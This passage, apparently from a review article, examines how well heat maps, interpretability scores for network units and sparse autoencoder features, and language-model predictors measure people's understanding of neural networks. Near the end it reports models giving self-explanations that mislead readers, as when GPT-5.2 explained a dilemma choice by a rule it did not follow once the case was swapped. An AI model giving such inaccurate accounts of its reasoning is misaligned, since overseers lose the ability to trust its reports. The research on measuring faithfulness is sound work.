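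They favour the explanation that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts it responds to. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. To test this, they cut out the regions each method marked as most important and calculated how similar the regions from the two classes looked. Methods whose regions looked more similar tended to have lower Utility. The correlations, calculated from the published scores, are −0.97 for huskies and wolves, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes, so only the first is stronger than the 0.81 threshold.

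The idea is plausible, but Colin and colleagues also make a stronger claim. They suggest that above some level of similarity, heat maps stop helping however faithful they are. One of their own results counts against this stronger claim, because Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411 on the leaves, at least as high as any method on the foxes, and still helped people significantly.

Faithful explanations might also fail to help because a network can reach its answers in ways so strange that an accurate account of them makes little sense to people. Ju and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage of text, then deleted the questions. The model gave the same answer as before 64% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers would barely mention the question, and a reader might well dismiss it as a mistake.

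### Moving the highlight

Comparing explanation methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their maps also look different. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own maps and varying only their accuracy.

They generated wavy lines, each 200 points long, and told participants that an AI sorted them into Class A and Class B. Each line was a random walk with a peak or valley, 30 points wide, added at a random position. An added peak meant Class A, and an added valley meant Class B. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heat map over the line showed where to look, but it didn't give away the class because it looked the same for a peak as for a valley.

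One group saw a highlight that covered the feature completely. For the others, the researchers moved it left or right until it overlapped 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. At 55%, the highlight was off by 13 or 14 points. The colours, smoothness and added noise stayed the same. Each of the 200 participants saw one kind of map. They made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without, and the maps stayed on screen throughout.

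In the second set of 20, participants predicted 69.0% of the classes correctly when the overlap was full, 62.5% when it was 85%, 54.4% when it was 70% and 52.5% when it was 55%. Guessing would give 50%.

For each of their five planned comparisons, Baer and colleagues asked whether accuracy was significantly lower with the worse map, and whether they could rule out a loss of at least 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20.

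| Overlap compared | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% with 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% with 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% with 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% with 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No loss of 10 points or more |

The three significant drops would remain significant after correcting for five comparisons. Baer and colleagues call them "meaningful" reductions, but they mean only that they couldn't rule out a loss of 10 points. The loss for the step from 85% to 70% could be as small as 2 points.

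This is the best evidence that faithfulness matters to people, because nothing else about the maps changed. The shape of the relationship is less clear. Baer and colleagues see a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors do no more harm. But at 70% overlap people were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. If accuracy fell steadily by 7 or 8 points per step until it reached 50%, the four results would be nearly the same. An easier task, in which people still did well at 70% overlap, could distinguish a threshold from a steady decline.

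### Who learned the rule

With perfect maps, few people scored near the average of 69%. They fell into two clusters, one scoring high and the other near chance, and 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%, and the scores were spread only slightly more widely than if everyone had guessed. Worse maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task, rather than made everyone a little less accurate.

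After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. The peaks and valleys were named by 14 of the 51 participants with perfect maps, 17 of the 51 with 85% overlap, and 4 of 50 and 2 of 48 in the two worst groups. Of the 23 participants with perfect maps who predicted accurately, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

Some of those 11 may have known what to look for but struggled to put it into words. Others may have learned to match shapes under the highlight without understanding why this worked. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the line beneath it, which suggests they never understood what the colours were for. People in the worst groups often didn't realise how little they had learned. Of those with 55% overlap, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI works, compared with 59% of those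 with perfect maps.

### Fitting the two studies together

Colin and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and prediction, but Baer and colleagues did. The results are compatible. Baer and colleagues had to move the highlight by 30% of its width before accuracy was clearly lower than with a perfect map, and two published heat-map methods may differ by less than that. Nobody knows where existing methods fall on this scale, because most real networks have no correct map to compare them with. Differences in how complicated the maps look and how well they suit the size of the cue can also easily hide a modest effect of faithfulness.

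The tests also differed in what participants had to do. Baer and colleagues describe the earlier participants as predicting from the explanations alone, but Colin and colleagues hid the maps during the test, so their participants had to apply a general lesson to new images. In the experiment with the wavy lines, a misplaced highlight directed people to the wrong part of the line they were judging. That makes accuracy more sensitive to errors in the map, and some of the drop may come from this rather than from a poorer understanding of the rule.

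Both studies suggest that a faithful map is not enough. More than half of the people with perfect maps stayed below 80%, although the rule was only "peak or valley" and the map showed exactly where to look. The fox task was a harder version of the same problem, because people had to work out which detail of an ear or a snout mattered. These results support rejecting maps that are badly wrong, if a trustworthy test can identify them, but give much less support for picking the best of 2,187 candidates by small differences in a deletion score.

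### Limits of a simulated classifier

Baer and colleagues used no AI in their experiment. They set the class of each line when they generated it and presented that class as an AI's decision. This let them know the correct map and control the overlap exactly, but it also limits how far the results apply.

The only error in the experiment's maps was a single highlight slightly out of place. A real heat map may scatter its highlights, miss one of two important regions or consistently favour strong edges, and people may cope with these errors better or worse than with a misplaced highlight. Overlap with a known region is also closer to a localisation score than to a deletion score, so the experiment doesn't show that improving a deletion score would help people. Every participant saw a map, so we can't tell whether a map with 55% overlap is worse than no map or just doesn't help.

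The simulated AI was also never wrong, so anyone who found the feature that defined the classes had found the feature the AI used. In a real network, the two features can differ. The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on snow, so a faithful map highlights the snow, and a person looking for a wolf may conclude that the map is wrong. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people believe a faithful map of a network that has learned the wrong feature.

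## Do automatic scores identify the network features people can interpret?

Heat maps and surrogates explain a network's outputs. Researchers also study parts inside the network, such as a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, to work out what makes each one respond. A part is interpretable in this sense if someone who has seen a few inputs that activate it can predict which others will. Networks can have millions of such parts, far more than anyone could test on people, so researchers want to identify the interpretable ones with an automatic score.

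### The intruding word

Researchers faced this problem with topic models before most of these networks existed. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics, each a list of words with probabilities. Researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues instead mixed a topic's most probable words with one improbable word, and asked people to find this intruder. People can easily pick out "invoice" from "finch, sparrow, invoice, robin, wren", but they can only guess if the topic's words have nothing in common.

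Models that predicted new documents better sometimes did worse on this test, so anyone who chose a model by its statistical fit could have got topics that were harder to understand.

### Naming units by overlap

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored the units of image classifiers, where a unit is a neuron or one of the grids in a layer. It used photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and other visual concepts. For each unit and concept, it calculated the intersection over union, across all the photographs, between the areas where the unit responds strongly and the areas where the concept is present. If a unit's highest overlap is above a threshold, the unit takes that concept's name, and networks with more named units rank higher. Bau and colleagues also had people check the names, and people accepted them more often in late layers than in early ones.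 This check did not test whether people could predict when a unit will respond.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that the score is limited by its list of concepts and that matching a listed concept is not the same as being interpretable. A unit that responds to red foreheads would score badly if the list had "head" but not "red forehead", although most people would understand the unit after seeing a few pictures.

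### Picking the next image

A more direct test applies forward simulation to a single unit of a network by asking people to predict its response. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activate a unit strongly and asked which of two new images would also do so. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

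Borowski and colleagues compared two ways of showing people what a unit responds to. In feature visualisation, a computer adjusts an artificial image until the unit responds as strongly as possible. The alternative, included as a simple baseline, was to show real photographs that activate the unit. People were right 82% of the time with the artificial images, but they were more accurate, faster and more confident with the photographs.

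Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to compare nine networks, covering 767 units with about 30 people per unit. Each person saw nine strongly activating images on one side, nine weakly activating images on the other, and the two new images in the middle. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. People scored about 80% with photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the almost ten-year-old GoogLeNet.

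That 80% overstates how predictable the units are, because one of the two new images was among the most activating in all of ImageNet and the other was among the least. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with artificial images. People may recognise the images that activate a unit most without knowing how it responds to ordinary ones.

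Zimmermann and colleagues also tried to predict which units people would find easy to interpret. They expected units with one clear peak of activity in the image to be easier than units with diffuse activity, and units that respond rarely to be easier than units that respond often. Neither property was meaningfully related to people's scores. The result for peaked versus diffuse activity bears directly on locality, and it covers hundreds of units, whereas most studies compare only three or four heat-map methods.

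People can sometimes pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating images show corn, for example, and one of the two new images also shows corn, a person can simply pick the other. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units from the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from another network, ViT-B/32.

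In the original experiment, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. These scores are 23 and about 26 points above the networks' new baselines, which reverses the order. The reversal is uncertain because sampling error in the two baselines alone could shift the difference by 3 points either way. But the control shows that small differences between networks on this test may be unrelated to how well people understand the units.

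### A score fitted to people's answers

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the human test in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) replaces the participant with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and whose training data included people's judgements of similarity.

For each question, the calculation works as follows:

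1. Take the new image that activates the unit. Average its similarity to the strongly activating examples, and subtract its average similarity to the weakly activating ones.
2. Do the same for the other new image.
3. Subtract the second result from the first to get a margin, d.
4. Convert the margin into a probability of answering correctly:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/0.16))

Suppose a unit responds to goldfinches. A new photograph of a goldfinch has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.25. A new photograph of a lorry has similarities of 0.30 and 0.40, a difference of −0.10. The margin between these differences is 0.35, which gives a probability of 0.90. If the two differences were equal, the margin would be 0 and the probability 0.5. The MIS is the average probability over 20 such questions.

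The constant 0.16 is the only number that the researchers fitted to people's answers, using 5% of the units in the 2023 data. (The paper prints it as a multiplier, but the scores of 0.99 that it reports are possible only if one divides by it.)

Across all the units in those data, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. Even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each unit's human score is a noisy estimate from about 30 answers. The correlation across whole networks was 0.98, but this is less impressive than it looks because two of the networks appear several times at different levels of difficulty, and it is easy to predict that people will do worse on harder questions.

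In a more important test, Zimmermann and colleagues then calculated the MIS for units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had yet tested on people. From each network they took the 42 units with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged about 0.6, and tested them on 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on units chosen at random. The correlation between the MIS and people's performance was 0.85, though choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise it.

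This result is the strongest evidence for a proxy metric in the literature on images. The researchers chose features by the score alone, before any person had seen them, and people's answers then matched the predictions. Locality, orthogonality and deletion scores have not passed a comparable test. The MIS had advantages that those metrics lack. It imitates the human task step by step, it uses a program trained on human judgements, and its makers could check it against hundreds of units.

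But MIS predicts people's answers to one test, and it shares that test's flaws. People can find the answer by elimination, using what a unit doesn't respond to, and the formula gives credit for this too. A unit could therefore have a high MIS even if people can't describe what it responds to.

Selecting the best existing units is also less demanding than training a network to score well, which Zimmermann and colleagues hope to do eventually. An optimiser might then find units whose most strongly activating images DreamSim rates as similar but people don't, much as a search for good deletion scores can find meaningless specks. Only a new human test on the trained network would reveal this.

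Even without such tricks, a high score may not be what a designer wants. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training data. Its average MIS was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became a better classifier. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as for the colour blue, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. Someone who used the MIS to decide when to stop training would stop after one pass, when the units are easy to interpret but the network still classifies poorly.

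The same pattern appeared across 835 networks with more than 70 million units, where more accurate classifiers tended to have lower average scores. This finding rests on the MIS alone, since people have tested only a tiny fraction of those units. A validated proxy makes a comparison of this size feasible, as it would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

Automatic scores have given conflicting results on whether sparse autoencoders make features more interpretable. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an earlier interpretability index and found that an autoencoder's features scored higher than the original neurons, and that features from a simpler clustering method scored higher still. An exploratory comparison using the MIS found no systematic difference between a network's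 original units and the features of two kinds of autoencoder.

### What sparse autoencoders are scored on

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once, known as L0. Reconstruction is how closely the autoencoder rebuilds the model's internal activity. For a language model, one can measure it by swapping in the rebuilt activity and checking how well the model still predicts the next word:

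loss recovered = (loss with activity erased − loss with rebuilt activity) ÷ (loss with activity erased − original loss)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. If erasing the activity raises the loss from 2.0 to 10.0, but replacing it with the autoencoder's rebuilt version raises the loss only to 2.4, the autoencoder recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 difference, or 95%.

Neither sparsity nor reconstruction measures whether a feature is meaningful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025) that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct every input perfectly with only one feature active at a time, by giving each possible input its own feature. Its sparsity and reconstruction would be ideal, but its features would be no easier to understand than the inputs. The surrogate whose "concept" is a copy of the goldfinch score has the same fault.

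Automated interpretability scores are meant to fill this gap. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model writes a description of a feature based on passages that activate it. The model then uses the description to tell which passages in a new set activate the feature and which were chosen at random, and the score is its accuracy. In an older version that takes more computation, the model predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

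Karvonen and colleagues included these measures in a set of eight, which they applied to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The measures often disagreed. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse than several others at combining sparsity with reconstruction. But it did best on five of the eight measures, including those that test whether features separate different concepts.

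Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to about 65,000 generally improved both reconstruction and automated interpretability. But in most designs it also made feature absorption worse, leaving more gaps such as a "bird" feature missing goldfinches.

These two results seem to conflict, because a feature with gaps should be harder to predict. The choice of test passages may explain this. The passages that should not activate the feature are random, and a random passage is very unlikely to mention a goldfinch. The language model can therefore describe the feature as "birds" and pass the test without being tested on the cases where that description fails. A person who relied on the description would wrongly expect the feature to activate whenever a passage mentions a goldfinch.

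*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these measures and found that automated interpretability scores were repeatable. In five runs on the same autoencoder with different random choices, the score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of about 0.02 between two autoencoders is unlikely to come from the scoring process alone. It is harder to establish whether the score measures the right thing. Chanin checked some of the other measures on artificial data with known features, but that check doesn't work for automated interpretability because those features have no meaning in words for a language model to describe.

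The measures agreed more when the autoencoders differed more. When Chanin compared two very different designs, the measures broadly agreed on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.44. With four variants of one design, the correlation was 0.08, which is close to no agreement. Researchers mostly use the measures to compare similar variants like these and decide whether a small change is an improvement. On several measures, retraining the variants with new random numbers changed which one ranked first.

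### Features of a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied Adebayo and colleagues' check with random parameters to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models.

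To score a feature, the researchers marked some of the words in a passage and had a language model judge, from the feature's description, whether these were the words that activated it. In the largest model, features from the randomised copies scored about as well as features from the trained one, though the trained and randomised versions were easier to tell apart in the smaller models. The method could produce low scores, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the model's representation of each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

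Features in the randomised models tended to respond to a single word or a handful of words. A person could easily describe a feature that activates only for the word "goldfinch" and predict its activations almost perfectly, so the result does not show that the score failed to measure interpretability. An autoencoder can find such features in a network that has learned nothing, because even a random network preserves differences between words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

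The scores may therefore identify features that people could interpret, but many of those features reveal little about what the network learned in training. The average score can even be higher for the less informative features. Heap and colleagues recommend always running the randomised comparison, and measuring how abstract features are as well as how easily a language model can describe them.

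### Two scores, two winners

Image researchers have had fewer automated interpretability scores to choose from. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the older version of the language-model test. They divided each picture into 16 squares and used a program to caption each one. A language model read the captions from five pictures, along with how strongly each square activated a feature, and guessed the feature's concept. It then predicted the activation of every square in ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

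They compared it with the monosemanticity score that Pach and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). This score measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature, on the assumption that a feature with one meaning responds to similar images. Pach and colleagues had also checked their score with people.

The comparison covered three autoencoder designs on three networks and three image collections. The table averages the published results for each design. "Highest cosine" is the cosine between the two most similar feature directions, so a lower value means the directions are more orthogonal.

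| Design | Features active at once | Highest cosine (range) | Language-model score | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

Matching pursuit had the best language-model score and the worst monosemanticity score. Orthogonality doesn't show which score is more reliable, because the design with the most nearly orthogonal directions came second on the language-model score and first on monosemanticity. According to the theory behind sparse autoencoders, sparse features and orthogonal directions should occur together, but here the least sparse design was the most orthogonal.

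Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that features are interpretable. The table supports this, with some reservations. The 27 combinations covered only three designs, and much of the pattern comes from differences between those designs. The monosemanticity scores also never exceeded 0.11, whereas Pach and colleagues had reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for autoencoders trained on whole images. The score may not be informative for autoencoders trained on small patches, even if it works for those trained on whole images.

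Human answers could be used to choose between the two scores, but the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues was too small. Its 16 participants predicted how strongly parts of each picture would activate two features, which people recognised as "branches" and "water". Across 14 pictures, the accuracy of their predictions correlated with the accuracy of the language model's at 0.62 (margin of error 0.13 to 0.87). This suggests that people and the language model tend to be less accurate on the same pictures. The survey can't show whether they are also less accurate on the same features, because rankings of only two features could easily match by chance.

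The language model also outperformed the people, scoring 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, compared with human averages of 0.51 and 0.63. People could therefore still struggle to predict a feature with a good automated score.

### Pointing to where a feature responds

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the largest recent study with people. (Julien Colin also led *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*.) They trained sparse autoencoders on six image networks and selected features that mattered for the networks' decisions. Two of the networks, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which train on large collections without such labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

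For each feature, people saw an artificial image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps of where it responds in them. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Neither task asked people to choose between images, so they couldn't find the answer by elimination. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

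The click score depends on how bright the chosen spot is relative to the rest of the feature's heat map. The brightest point scores 100, the dimmest scores 0, and a spot of average brightness scores 50. A language program measured how closely the wording of different people's descriptions agreed. A shorter paper on the click test, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), gives each network's accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs.

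| Network | Click score | Agreement of descriptions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% |

ViT-B did better on both tests than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, so a survey of how well they felt they understood the features would have ranked that network first, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions.

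The size of the gap depends on the tool that made the heat maps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from a second tool, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and DINOv3 to 72.4, which cut ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. ViT-B still ranked first, but the click test provides weaker support than the first set of scores suggested for the claim that foundation models are clearly harder to interpret.

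They then looked for properties of the networks that could predict these results. Accuracy did not. The best predictor was the locality of the features, in the sense of compactness. They measured it with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − sum of brightness ÷ square root of the sum of squared brightness) ÷ (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels. H is 1 if all the brightness is on one pixel and 0 if it is spread evenly over the image. If a photograph of a bird is divided into 100 squares, evenly highlighting the two squares on its forehead gives an H of 0.95, and evenly highlighting the 30 squares around the whole bird gives 0.50.

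Average H had a correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.82 with the agreement between descriptions, and 0.99 with plausibility. Plausibility measures how well the descriptions matched the images that activate the feature, as scored by a program that compares text with pictures. These correlations are by far the strongest results in favour of locality.

The click scoring doesn't seem to be responsible, because it puts compact features at a disadvantage. With a compact highlight, most of the photograph is dimmer than average, so random clicks score below 50. If 80% of the pixels are dimmer than average, random clicks average 35. People may still do well on compact features without understanding them, because a click on the most noticeable object will often hit the highlight. But that can't explain the agreement between written descriptions.

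A bigger problem is that there were only six networks. The paper reports at least 27 correlations between properties of the networks and human results, and after correcting for that many tests, only the one between locality and plausibility would remain significant. The click score also had a high correlation, 0.84, with how often a network agrees with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate the two explanations.

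The result also seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment, in which units with a clear peak of activity were no easier than diffuse ones, but the two can both be true. A person can choose between two whole images without knowing where in the image a unit responds, so locality may matter less for that task than for pointing. The earlier experiment also compared individual neurons, while the newer one compared the averages of whole networks. Networks with more local features could be easier to interpret for some other reason, even if locality made no difference between features of the same network.

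The comparison between DINOv3 and DINOv2 hints that locality itself might help. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score is almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's, while the two networks have nearly the same accuracy. But they also differ in other ways. A better experiment would train two copies of one network, one with the part of the training that encourages local features and one without it, and have people click on the features of both.

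## Can a language model stand in for the human predictor?

Researchers can use a second language model to test candidate explanations, instead of recruiting people to test every one. The second model reads an explanation and predicts the outputs of the model being explained. The explanation's score is the second model's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

Replacing the human predictor with a second language model keeps the logic of forward simulation, so it comes closer to measuring understanding than locality or a deletion score does. But it is still a proxy metric, and it works only if the explanations that help the second model also help people.

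### Training an agent for each task

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. A researcher trains a small model, the agent, on the information that participants would see in a user study, together with the right answers. The agent then answers new questions. The researcher trains one agent per explanation method and tests the most promising methods in a real user study.

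Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's results on census records. For the other two, they ran their own studies with 20 people per condition. In one study, people judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature rose, and in the other, whether its training data contained a certain error. One of the explanations, GAM, comes from a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The agents' scores below are for the largest amount of data tested.

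| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Is there a data error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

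Explanations that gave the agent a large advantage also helped people, but small differences in the agent's results weren't matched in people's. On the second task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

The agreement is encouraging, but the second task was a fairly easy test of the method because a researcher could have predicted the ranking that the agents confirmed. Earlier work had already argued that SHAP scores don't show whether raising a feature raises the output, and Chen and colleagues expected LIME to do better.

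The human and agent results on forward simulation are also not closely comparable. The agent saw an explanation of the record it was predicting, so LIME could reveal the answer, while Hase and Bansal's participants saw no such explanation in the forward test. The human figures in the table also appear to be the participants' averages for census records, which combine the forward and counterfactual tests.

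*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compared SimEvals with an existing user study on fraud detection. Neither found a significant difference between three explanation methods. This is weak evidence that the two agree, because two tests too small to detect a difference would give the same result.

SimEvals are more useful for rejecting explanations than for approving them. If a well-trained agent can't do the task with an explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and people are unlikely to do better. If the agent succeeds, people may still not work out how to use the information.

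### Teaching a student model

In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), the predictor is a student model that learns to imitate a teacher model. The student receives the teacher's explanations during training but not during testing, so they can't give away the test answers. Explanations written by people helped the student. Among the automatic methods, attention, the weight the teacher gave each word, helped most.

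However, the student models that learned best did so through their own attention. People can't adjust themselves to match a list of attention weights, so this ranking may partly reflect how easily one network can copy each explanation from another.

Researchers still use trained predictors to estimate how useful explanations are to people. The predictor in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) has the same architecture as the model it predicts, which makes it good at imitating that model but an odd substitute for a person. It also receives explanations of the test items, and those explanations can reveal the answers.

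### Asking what an explanation implies

A language model can read a written explanation without special training. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind SimEvals, used this ability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to test language models' explanations of their own answers. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly too, so the explanation has misled the reader if the model says they can't.

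For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions. A judge, either a person or a model, decided what answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers dropped questions for which it implied none. They then calculated two scores:

precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer ÷ follow-ups with an implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups with an implied answer

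If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 83%. Its generality is high if the six questions are very different from one another.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned step by step before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when models had to justify an answer they had not chosen, so the score can detect very bad explanations. But precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of might not make its behaviour easier to predict.

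Precision does not measure how much an explanation improves a reader's predictions, though. GPT-4 answers most such questions correctly, so a reader could have predicted many of its answers without any explanation.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the model judges agreed with people, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On general knowledge, kappa was 0.50 between two people, 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.34 between the older GPT-3 and people. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies, kappa was 0.27 between two people and 0.30 between GPT-4 and people.

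GPT-4 was therefore about as good a judge as another person, but that is a weak standard because people's agreement with one another was low, especially on the second task. The judges were also deciding what an explanation logically implies, and a model can match people at that but still differ from them in how well it predicts another model.

### A benchmark with no right answers

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to predict how two small language models answer yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring. The questions have no objectively right answer, so a predictor can't do well just by knowing the facts. GPT-4 saw ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted the model's answer to a new question, for which it saw no explanation.

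There were four kinds of explanation: contrasting examples, the model's own written reasons, and two types of important-word lists. On average across the topics, none reliably improved on the ten examples alone.

To check whether this happened because GPT-4 can't use explanations, Mills and colleagues tested it on an artificial model whose workings they knew. They measured its error by the KL divergence, which is 0 for perfect predictions. The error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of what mattered, and 0.16 with the model's actual weights. GPT-4 could use a good explanation, so the problem is more likely to be the explanations, at least for these two models.

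### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result with 18 later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model judged whether a described patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, who differed in no more than two details. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

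normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, it adds 8 of the 25 points left to gain, so the normalized gain is 32%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, equivalent to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The average was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It carried on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

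These results don't necessarily conflict with *ALMANACS*. The smallest models that Mayne and colleagues tested tended to explain themselves worst, and *ALMANACS* used small, older models. Mayne and colleagues also gave their predictors an explanation of a nearly identical case, which is easier to apply than the ten explanations of looser matches in *ALMANACS*.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information specific to the model by replacing them with explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For GPT-5 models, the normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. They conclude that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. The consistent drop supports this, but roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained. Different models may weigh the same symptoms in similar ways, which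 would make another model's explanation nearly accurate, or any sensible discussion of the case may help the predictor.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in reading comprehension. GPT-5-mini used a smaller model's answer to one question about a passage to predict its answer to another. Including the smaller model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. Quoting the sentence that most influenced the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, and including an explanation written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4. But about three-quarters of the gain from Llama 3's reasoning remained when GPT-5-mini used that reasoning to predict other models' answers.

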